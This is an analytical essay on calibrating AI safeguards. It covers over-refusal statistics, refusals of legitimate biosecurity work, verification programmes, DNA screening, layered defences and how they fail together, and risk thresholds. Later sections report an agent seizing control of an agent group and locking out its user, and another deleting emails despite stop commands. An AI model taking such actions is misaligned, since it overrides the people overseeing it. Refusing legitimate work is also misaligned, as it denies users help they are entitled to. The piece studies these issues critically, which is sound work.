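If refusals were independent, a student who needed answers to five questions about hardening a system would get all five only about 6% of the time.

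Requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. The words may not account for the whole difference, because people use them more often when asking about riskier tasks. But it is hard to ask for help with malicious software without using words that sound malicious, so a filter that relies on vocabulary will wrongly refuse requests from the people who deal with attacks most.

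Strangely, explaining that the work was authorised didn't help. When the researchers removed such statements from prompts, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. There is good reason for a model to ignore an unsupported claim of permission, since an attacker can type the same words. But the claim shouldn't make a refusal more likely, because an honest student is surely at least as likely as a criminal to mention being in a student contest.

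The study's data include no attackers, so it can't show how many attacks the same refusals would have prevented. It also appeared in March, before Fable 5, so its percentages don't describe the newer filters.

### Attackers who use open models

Some defenders think that strict filters don't stop serious attackers. Bianco (2026), writing for the security company Cisco Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that attackers can choose an open model with few restrictions, such as GLM-5.2, or remove the safety training from another one. Defenders who rely on commercial services then face refusals that attackers don't.

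His best example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The company's usual commercial model refused to help with the forensic work, and switching to GLM-5.2 delayed its response. Hugging Face could switch because hosting open models is its business. A hospital or a small bank would probably have found switching much harder.

Anthropic replies that Fable 5 can do things that other models can't. Without filters, it would have the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. An attacker who has to use GLM-5.2 instead therefore loses valuable abilities. Anthropic says it doesn't want to block users from finding flaws that widely available models can also find, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about them.

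Both arguments can be right about different requests. Blocking Fable 5 from explaining a piece of malicious software mostly hurts defenders if an open model can already explain it. But if only Fable 5 could find a flaw in a well-protected browser, a filter could prevent an attack. The threshold should therefore depend on both how alarming the request sounds and how much the model adds to what attackers already have.

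By this standard, Fable 5's first cybersecurity filter was too strict, since Anthropic admits the filter blocked a large fraction of low-risk work as a precaution. Letting Fable 5.1 search for flaws was a good correction. Bianco's argument gets stronger as open models improve, and he thinks they have already closed most of the gap in reasoning. But that would justify looser filters only on tasks where open models have caught up, not the removal of all filters from a model that still leads in writing exploits.

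Defenders can also keep an open model ready for emergencies, as Bianco recommends. That reduces the harm of a refusal, but it requires computers, skilled staff and practice before an attack begins.

### What verification costs and whom it shuts out

Verifying users would help with the dual-use requests that classifiers can't settle. Suppose one request in 100,000 from the general public is malicious, compared with one in ten million from vetted defenders. If a particular request is 1,000 times as common among attackers as among honest users, it has about a 1% chance of being malicious when it comes from the public, but only about 0.01% when it comes from a vetted defender. With a threshold of 0.1%, the filter should block the request from the public and allow the same request from the defender.

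Anthropic has two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gives security workers access to some Opus and Sonnet models with looser filters, and in September Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program is for biologists who want to use Mythos 5.1 for professional research. OpenAI has a similar scheme for cybersecurity. *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes how Liu applied to Anthropic's programme after enrolling in OpenAI's. A defender who wants to compare the two companies' models has to qualify with each company separately.

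Applying for verification takes time, and applicants have to tell a company who they are and what they are working on. Approval that comes a week later may be useless to someone investigating a break-in. Verification therefore works best for people who know in advance they will need it, such as the staff of a security firm. It does little for an administrator who deals with one serious attack in a career.

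The most capable versions are the hardest to get. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, although the company was working with the government to add more partners in the US and abroad. A hospital in Kenya may face the same attackers as one in Ohio, and it probably has less money for other defences. Nationality isn't a good measure of trustworthiness, but governments can enforce a rule based on nationality more easily than one based on trustworthiness.

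Biologists had been waiting even longer. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme but hadn't opened it to the wider profession. Laboratory heads who passed a separate check could get Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, but Anthropic said biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to Opus models. The company considers medicine one of the greatest opportunities for AI, and its staff report that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times as fast. If outside scientists could gain even a small part of that speedup, each month of waiting would lose them a good deal of progress.

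The safeguards also reduced users' privacy, whether or not they had asked for special access. From June, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep all their traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests and find false alarms. A hospital or law firm might not be able to accept that. In September, the company began letting eligible customers use Fable without retention while it prepared a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers.

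Verification also can't prove that someone will behave well. An employee of an approved company may misuse the model, and a criminal may steal an approved account. Anthropic therefore keeps the other filters in place, so a biologist cleared for drug research still can't use Mythos 5.1 to write exploits. If the biologist turns out to be dangerous, Anthropic can close the account, but it can't take back the answers the model has already given.

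## Screening and repair outside the AI companies

A person who gets dangerous answers from a model still needs the means to use them. Making a virus requires genetic material, and breaking into a hospital's network requires an unrepaired software flaw. Companies that sell DNA and people who maintain software can therefore stop some attacks even after every safeguard on the model has failed.

### What a DNA supplier checks

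Biologists order custom DNA online from companies that make it. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that his company and other careful suppliers compare each order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many matches are innocent, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need such sequences too.

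A screening rule has to specify the shortest piece to check, how similar a piece must be to a known danger to be flagged, and which customers to investigate.

Biologists measure the length of genetic sequences in nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. American guidance from 2010 concentrated on sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, while the newest rules cover sequences as short as 50. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that experts settled on 50 as a compromise between safety and what suppliers can manage. A lower minimum catches dangerous material that a 200-nucleotide minimum would miss. It also raises more false alarms, because a short sequence is more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance, just as a four-word phrase appears in more books than a whole paragraph.

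Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* that lowering the minimum screened length from 200 nucleotides to 50 flags an additional 2% or so of sequences. Suppliers may be able to afford flag rates of 1% to 5% on genes, which sell for about $0.23 a nucleotide. But a laboratory can order 600,000 short fragments at less than $0.0006 a nucleotide. If each fragment has 50 nucleotides, the whole order costs under $18,000, and the lower minimum adds about 12,000 flags. If a reviewer paid $54 an hour spent one minute on each added flag, the review would cost the supplier $10,800.

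Gemler and colleagues would therefore judge such an order as a whole. A harmless study of many variants of one viral gene might set off 1,000 flags while covering very little of the virus's genome. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening tools and so have a commercial interest in cheap screening, but their arithmetic is hard to dispute.

A better database also reduces false alarms. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which checks pieces as short as 30 nucleotides. Its designers removed entries from its list of hazards if they matched harmless organisms. In a later version of the paper, only 0.85% of more than 150,000 sequences ordered by customers matched a controlled organism or a human virus. About half of those matches came from viruses that no rule regulates, although several suppliers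 had asked for alerts about them. Whether those alerts are false alarms depends on which viruses a supplier worries about.

### How similar is too similar

According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the American framework of 2024 treated a piece of DNA as a sequence of concern if its best match was a regulated organism or toxin, unless an unregulated one had the identical sequence. That rule is easy to program, but it flags harmless genes that come from dangerous microbes. It can also miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list. The framework was due to switch from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. A new policy replaced the framework in November.

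Screening tools do well on a standard test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without the answers, and *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern. Gemler and colleagues later ran another tool, UltraQUICK, on the same data. It missed 2% of the sequences of concern and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones. The tools agree less on harder material. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* describes a collection of 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives and other sources. Four screening systems agreed on just over 80% of them, and a supplier's error rate can't be established until someone decides which sequences should be flagged.

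A strict limit on misses can also make a weak tool useless. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) set a threshold that kept expected misses to 5% and tested it on toxins from families missing from the reference list. A tool that only compared sequences with the list had to flag every harmless sequence to stay within the limit, because the new toxins looked no more suspicious than anything else. Hasan then added the judgments of five language models and a second measure of similarity. With these additions, the tool missed no toxins in ten tests and raised no false alarms in nine of them.

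The guarantee still depends on how many known hazards the tester has. If the tester uses n of them to set the threshold, the lowest miss rate anyone can certify is 1 / (n + 1). Hasan's data could support a limit of 1.77%, but a limit of 0.1% would take at least 999 examples, about 18 times as many as Hasan had. If a regulator required the 0.1% limit by law without collecting those examples, no supplier could prove that it complied.

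The list and the software also need constant updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a gap in screening software that researchers reported in a paper in October 2025, after the companies had fixed it.

### What it costs to check a customer

Software is the cheap part of screening. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out that the expense comes from skilled people who review the flags. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, quote these estimates for gene-length orders:

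| | Checking the sequence | Checking the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Average order | £0.10 | £0.95 |
| Flagged order | £0.53 | £73 |

Each flagged order costs £73, so flagging one more percentage point of orders adds about £0.73 to the average cost per order. If a shorter minimum length raised the share flagged by two points, it would add £1.46, more than both checks cost now.

Acelas and colleagues tried to make the customer check cheaper. They gave AI models and two human experts 41 customer profiles and asked them to confirm each person's employer, email address and relevant research, and to look for sanctions. The best model was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89% for the experts. With a model doing the check and a human reviewing its report, each check cost $1.18 instead of $14.04. Neither cost includes writing to the customer for more documents.

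Under the cost rule, a supplier whose investigations cost a twelfth as much should investigate at roughly a twelfth of the former probability of danger. The supplier would also have to count the customer's delay. That delay would be longer for some customers, such as students, technicians, new companies and researchers in poorer countries, who often have little public record for a screener to find.

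Acelas and colleagues had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because the models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. These refusals were false alarms, and they hindered another safeguard.

### Who has to screen

The United States issued a stricter DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines that print DNA in a laboratory must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Violators can lose federal funding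 for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and this gap probably matters more than the choice between 50 and 200 nucleotides. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and Gammack complains that suppliers who skip it may take orders away from those who screen. 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further doubts from biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves out DNA printers already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford isn't sure that NIST will get the money to do its part.

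National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that could close the main gap by directing the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The signatories call screening one of the least restrictive biosecurity measures available. That seems fair, since over 99% of sequences pass and a typical biologist would hardly notice the check.

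Europe is further behind. The research institute RAND notes that no law requires screening across the European Economic Area. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make suppliers assess whether a customer has a legitimate need, but Acelas and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that it was still a draft. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists guidance that the United Kingdom published in October 2024. According to Acelas and colleagues, no country explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers as of July 2026.

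IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* proposes targets for both kinds of error. Under these targets, more than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and honest customers would still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

### Which software flaws to fix first

Software maintainers also get more warnings than they can handle. Researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year, and attackers use only a small share of them. FIRST, an international association of security teams, used about 139,000 flaws known by October 2023 to compare two rules for choosing which to fix. The first rule is to fix every flaw with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. The second is to fix every flaw with at least a 10% estimated chance that attackers will use it within 30 days.

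| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws it covers | Share of repairs that dealt with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| At least a 10% chance of attack | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The second rule takes about a twentieth of the work but misses twice as many of the flaws that attackers use. A 10% threshold makes sense if a missed attack is only nine times as bad as an unnecessary repair. That threshold may suit a small shop, but it looks much too lax for a hospital.

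Deadlines for fixing software flaws involve a similar choice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers already use. In 2021, it ordered federal agencies to fix recent flaws within two weeks of listing and older ones within six months. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details, but only seven if attacks have begun.

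Those deadlines were set when turning a known flaw into a working attack usually took a skilled person. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that two weeks may now be too long. But rushing is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

A head start helps defenders only if they use it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack on 14 March 2017, 59 days before the attack began. WannaCry still hit more than 200,000 computers, largely because their owners hadn't installed the fix. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview also gave defenders a head start, but its value depends on owners installing fixes, which is slow. An organisation that controls its own machines can make better use of the time, as Anthropic did when it fixed security issues during its training delay.

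### Resilience or restriction

DNA screening and software repair are effective whichever model an attacker uses, even one that nobody can withdraw. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society should rely more on such defences than on restrictions on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt.

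One of their arguments is that a model rarely has enough context to recognise misuse. It often can't distinguish a marketing email from a scam, but an email provider can see that the sender has written to thousands of strangers, and a browser can block a fake website. So the main defences belong where the harm would happen.

They also think restrictions on models are brittle. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a capable model, and a policy that relies on keeping such models scarce may fail when one leaks. Restrictions also concentrate AI in a few companies, whose mistakes then affect everybody. Better software and better preparation for epidemics would be useful even if AI turned out to be fairly harmless, so people can support them without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

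Some attacks spread faster than anyone can repair the damage. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help against natural epidemics too. International health planners hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, though the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. If infections doubled every five days, ten cases would become about ten million in 100 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid each other, but many people would die before the vaccine arrived. Software is easier to repair because a fix can reach millions of machines in a day, although hospitals and power stations often can't restart their equipment at short notice.

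Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest for scams and ordinary hacking, where each attack does limited damage and defenders can learn from it, and weakest for an engineered epidemic. A filter that only delays such an epidemic is still valuable while the outer defences are unfinished, although they could fairly answer that a filter on one company's model won't stop a pathogen made with another's. A developer that loosened its biology filter today because suppliers screen DNA would be relying on an American policy that won't take full effect until October 2027 and doesn't cover private buyers.

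## How the strictness of one layer affects the others

Whether a developer can safely loosen one safeguard because another exists depends on how often both fail on the same attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". It gives the formula for the best case. If layer i misses a share mᵢ of attacks and all n layers fail independently, the share that gets past every layer is

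m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through 0.1% of them. If 5% of attacks share a trait that defeats all three layers, at least 5% get through, which is at least fifty times as many. Testing each layer alone would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss only 10%.

If any layer can block a request, false alarms add up, because a harmless request has to pass every layer. Three layers that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests let through 0.98³, or 94.1%, of them, so together they block about 5.9%. The table extends both calculations to more layers, assuming that false alarms are independent.

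| Layers | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through if 5% defeat every layer | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 9.6% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 5.00% | 18.3% |

If the layers share a weakness, adding layers four to ten stops almost no more attacks but triples the number of honest users turned away. Overlap among the layers' false alarms reduces that number. If every layer wrongly blocked the same 2% of harmless requests, the total would stay at 2% however many layers there were.

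### What one more layer adds

Suppose a service with the three flawed layers receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and its operator considers adding a fourth layer with the same error rates. If the new layer shares the others' weakness, it stops about 0.001 more harmful requests and wrongly blocks another 18,800 harmless ones. Adding it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 14 million times as bad as a false alarm. A layer without the shared weakness would stop about 0.45 more harmful requests for the same number of false alarms, so it would be worthwhile if a miss were at least about 42,000 times as bad.

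Even a poor layer can be valuable if its failures are unrelated to the others'. One that missed half of all attacks would cut the share getting through from 5% to 2.5%, while one that caught everything except the attacks with the shared trait would leave it at 5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) likewise argues that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safety technique to a more reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of existing techniques.

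The threshold at one layer should also depend on the layers after it. If a miss costs $100,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $10, as before, a filter should refuse when the chance of harm is about 0.01% or higher. If a later, independent layer will catch 90% of what the filter misses, each miss costs only $10,000 on average, and the filter's threshold can rise to about 0.1%. If the later layer has the same weaknesses as the filter, it gives no reason to loosen the filter.

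This makes it risky for separate teams to set their own thresholds. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks let 1% through. If each team relies on the other and lets its own layer miss 30%, the total rises to 9%. A mistake in one layer can also leave another unused. OpenAI ran no monitor on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model.

### Why safeguards fail together

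Engineers have known for decades that building things separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people working separately had written to meet the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

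AI models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. Other researchers found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company that uses one model to do a job and a closely related model to check it may therefore have much less protection than two independent layers would give.

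*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) discusses a study of stacked AI safeguards in which layers failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent, mostly because some cases were hard for every layer.

Dung and Mai look for shared causes of failure among seven methods for making AI models behave as intended. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many such causes, though with notable differences. One cause is the "safety tax", which includes any performance or money that a developer gives up for safety. For example, building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would be safe, but hardly anyone would accept the loss. A developer unwilling to accept such losses may weaken all its safeguards at once, however different they are technically.

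False alarms are part of that tax. A layer that blocks too much legitimate work can therefore put the other layers at risk, because a company losing customers or weeks of research may look for savings in those layers too.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strong the correlations are. It also leaves out monitoring and capability tests, which Dung and Mai consider promising partly because they differ from the methods studied. The most independent layers are probably those that rely on different information. A DNA supplier sees the order and the customer's address but not the conversation with the AI model, so wording that gets past a filter doesn't help get the order approved.

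### When a second check should review the first

In the examples so far, any layer could block a request on its own. An operator can also run a second check only on the requests that the first one flags, and block a request only if both flag it.

Suppose a quick check catches 99% of dangerous requests, flags 10% of harmless ones and costs $100 per million requests. A careful check catches 95%, flags 1% and costs $10,000 per million. If their errors are independent, the operator has these choices:

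| Arrangement | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 99% | 10% | $100 |
| Careful check alone | 95% | 1% | $10,000 |
| Either check can block | 99.95% | 10.9% | $9,100 |
| Careful check reviews what the quick one flags | 94% | 0.1% | $1,100 |

The sequence in the last row misses about one more dangerous request in a hundred than the careful check alone, but it raises only a tenth as many false alarms and costs about a ninth as much. This is why OpenAI puts small, oversensitive classifiers in front of its slower AI reviewers.

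The quick check has to be oversensitive because the requests it lets through never reach the careful check. If the quick check caught only 80% of dangerous requests, the two together would catch at most 80%, even if the careful check were perfect.

A sequence suits a system with many cases, a careful check that uses a lot of resources, and enough time to wait for the verdict. If an agent is about to delete a database, the quick check has to pause it until the careful check finishes, or the verdict will come too late. If a miss would be catastrophic, letting either check block a request may be worth the extra false alarms. In the table, letting either check block misses one dangerous request in 2,000, while the sequence misses about one in 17.

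### When more layers are the wrong investment

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (Oscar Delaney, as OscarD, 2025) treats defence in depth as a choice about whether to use a limited budget for several modest layers or one very strong one.

He sees good reasons for spreading the money across layers. The first improvements to any layer are usually the cheapest. Different layers can use people with different skills, and different threats may need different defences. DNA screening, for example, does nothing about a virus that jumps from animals to people. A weak layer may also delay an attacker or reveal that an attack has begun.

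The case for relying on several layers gets weaker when one fault can disable many of them, as when every alarm, camera and lock in a building depends on the same power supply. Unlike a natural hazard, an intelligent attacker makes this worse by looking for the weak point in each layer. Delaney argues that one highly secure layer would be better against a state's hackers, who could get past any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs.

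Layers also differ in value for money. He suggests that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been a better investment than many of the other precautions. Each added layer makes the whole system harder to understand, which creates more chances for mistakes and for the parts to interfere with each other.

zeshen, a reader of Delaney's post, objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one may fail, not as a reason to accept weaker barriers. Delaney replied that this would be ideal, but that money is limited.

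Whether one strong layer is better than several weaker ones depends on how often the same attack defeats all the weaker ones. Suppose the same budget buys either one layer that misses 1% of attacks or three layers that each miss 10%. If the three fail independently, together they miss only 0.1%. They become worse than the single layer once more than about 0.9% of attacks share a trait that defeats all three. Because such a small overlap can erase the advantage, an operator should have good evidence of independence before choosing several weak layers over a strong one.

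Delaney would prefer one strong, easily checked argument to many fuzzy ones for the hardest case, which is showing that an AI far more intelligent than people is safe. But he admits that such arguments are hard to find and may contain unnoticed mistakes. The possibility of mistakes is a reason to keep other layers even after somebody produces a convincing proof.

### Whether resistance to misuse can cause misbehaviour

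A strict layer could also create dangers that other layers have to handle. Simeon Campos, who posts as simeon_c (2026), argues this in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*. He thinks developers face a trade-off between misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, and misalignment, in which the model acts against its users' intentions.

Developers train models to refuse help with cyberattacks or biological weapons even when someone tries persistent and sophisticated tricks. Campos argues that resistance this strong spreads to anything related to the forbidden subject, so that the model treats legitimate users as threats and may take drastic steps against them, including attempts to gain power. He describes the effect in human terms, as trauma and paranoia, but his argument depends only on the training generalising too broadly.

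The incident happened at his own company in November 2026. According to his account, which thezvi quotes in *AI #196*, his co-founder, known as Davidad, asked a group of AI agents about replicating an old software vulnerability to test a security product. Content filters made the lead agent stop working. An agent running OpenAI's Astra 6.2 then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked Davidad out of his main interface with the agents.

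These events are worrying, but they are weak evidence for the trade-off. The account comes from one company, and nobody has rerun the task with weaker safeguards to see whether the takeover still happens. The agent might have reacted the same way if a power failure had stopped the lead agent. Even if the safeguards were the cause, the trigger in this account was a filter, whereas Campos mostly criticizes the resistance that developers train into the model.

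Agents also act against legitimate users for unrelated reasons. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. She said that when the software condensed the agent's earlier context, it lost her instruction to ask for approval.

With enough incidents, some will fit almost any theory. According to Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded more than 1,600 reports in 2026 of AI systems ignoring instructions, bypassing safeguards or acting against users' intentions. If 5% of them had followed a question about a restricted subject by coincidence, 80 would seem to support Campos.

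There is better evidence that models apply rules too broadly. *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a study in which Pattison, Manuali and colleagues asked 18 configurations of AI models to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models refused in 75.4% of 19,430 responses, though in more than half of those refusals they still engaged with the reason the rule had no authority. Grok-4 helped more often than the GPT-5.4 models, but it also helped with a third of the control requests. These results fit one half of Campos's argument, but refusing a reasonable request is very different from locking someone out of a computer system.

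One experiment Campos asks for would test the same model on tasks that range from cybersecurity to obviously unrelated subjects. He predicts that misbehaviour will rise steeply near cybersecurity. Another would compare models with different amounts of safety training, each under filters that range from absent to very strict. This would be especially useful because it could separate the effect of the training from that of the filters. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of misbehaviour from a 2% rate, a number that is practical for automated tests.

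His third test is less convincing. He wants OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If the share for closed models was above half, he would remove the cybersecurity safeguards trained into them. But that share leaves out the attempts that the safeguards stopped. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with closed models, of which the safeguards stop 900 and 100 succeed, and carry out 50 attacks with open models. Closed models then account for two-thirds of the successful attacks, yet removing the safeguards could allow 900 more.

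For now, Campos would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that end an agent's work, and greatly expand efforts to improve defences. For biology, he would keep the filters but remove the resistance trained into the model. The biology proposal is more cautious because a separate filter would still protect against misuse, and the developer can adjust it without retraining the model. Dropping most cybersecurity protection because of one incident would be premature, especially since he accepts that it would help unskilled attackers.

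A developer could first change what happens after a filter triggers, for example by passing the question to a weaker model or pausing the whole group of agents until a person has looked at the problem. Neither change would require the developer to allow more dangerous requests.

### Strict early or strict late

A limit on training affects everyone who might have used the model, including people who would never have asked it anything dangerous. If the limit is set by treaty or law, correcting a mistake may take years. A filter affects only the people whose requests it blocks, and its developer can change it quickly, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter.

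Late layers are more likely to let something dangerous through, partly because they have to judge so many cases. A regulator might have to assess a few dozen large training runs a year, while a filter has to assess millions of requests a day. Late layers can also all fail together, because a thief who copies a model's weights bypasses the release decision, the filters, the identity checks and the developer's monitoring. If a model has a 10% chance of being stolen, its late safeguards have at least a 10% chance of failing, however well they otherwise work together.

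Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says there is a good chance that very powerful systems would leak or be stolen if a company built them and then delayed their release for safety. He said this in an interview that thezvi discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he concludes that developers should probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough for them to slow down later.

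His argument supports a temporary early limit better than a permanent one. A developer can still start a postponed training run later, but nobody can take back stolen weights. Better security would also strengthen every late layer, making a strict early limit less necessary. Anthropic's six-week delay partly served this purpose.

The delay does less good if rivals keep training, because thieves can then steal a comparable model from a rival. Only the defences outside the AI companies could then stop the thieves.

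## Deriving thresholds from an acceptable level of harm

Even if every layer works as planned, someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. One approach is to start with the amount of harm people will tolerate and work backwards to something testers can measure.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that a company first set a risk threshold, such as a rule that no model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. The company then uses this limit to help set capability thresholds, and relies mainly on those when deciding whether to release a model.

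To turn an acceptable level of risk into a capability threshold, the company needs a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm. Suppose 100 people a year would try to use the model for an attack, and filters stop 99 of them. The model could then raise the remaining person's chance of success by at most one in 10,000 without exceeding the acceptable risk. Without the filters, the limit would be one in a million for each of the 100 people.

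No laboratory trial could check such a limit, because researchers would need about 30,000 novices to have a 95% chance of seeing even one extra success at a rate of one in 10,000. Testers can find out whether a model solves laboratory problems better than experts do, which is a cruder but practical measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to decide mainly by capability.

Stating the risk is still useful because it puts different dangers on one scale. Without it, a company might accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a cyber disaster while holding back models over a one-in-a-million chance of an equally bad epidemic. Setting a limit before testing also makes it harder for a company to accept whatever level of risk the tests reveal. The limit can also show that a capability threshold is too strict. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability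 could cause a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was.

A company might produce a low estimate to stay under its limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that no single person controls the result. This helps against deliberate cheating, but small biases multiply across stages. If five assessors each estimate half the true probability of their stage, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

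Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would treat the risk threshold as one consideration among several. That is sensible, but it lets a company ignore the threshold whenever it is inconvenient. A company that overrides its own threshold should at least have to publish the estimate and explain its decision.

### A calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to do the whole calculation for cybercrime. As their example, they asked what would happen if anyone could use Claude Mythos Preview online.

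1. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year. The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
2. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to national-scale sabotage. For each kind, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. Ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, account for 50,000 × 50% × $4 million, or $100 billion.
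3. They estimate what the model would add. For the same kind of ransomware, they assume 10% more attempts and a 60% success rate for the new ones, which gives 5,000 × 60% × $4 million, or $12 billion.
4. They add up the ten results and get $67.9 billion a year.
5. They compare this with a limit of $1 billion. To stay below it, the company would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

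The result depends heavily on who gets access:

| Who can use the model | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, as a download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

The large drop for approved customers comes from assuming that vetting and monitoring would remove 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled attackers and 91% of the exposure to the most skilled. Anterola and colleagues made up these percentages to illustrate the method, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

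They are more confident that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion. Even with the lowest baseline, $100 billion, they estimate $13.6 billion. They also leave out the help AI gives defenders, but even if that help cancelled all the extra harm from simple attacks such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain.

The estimate could also be too low, because it includes only additional attacks. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

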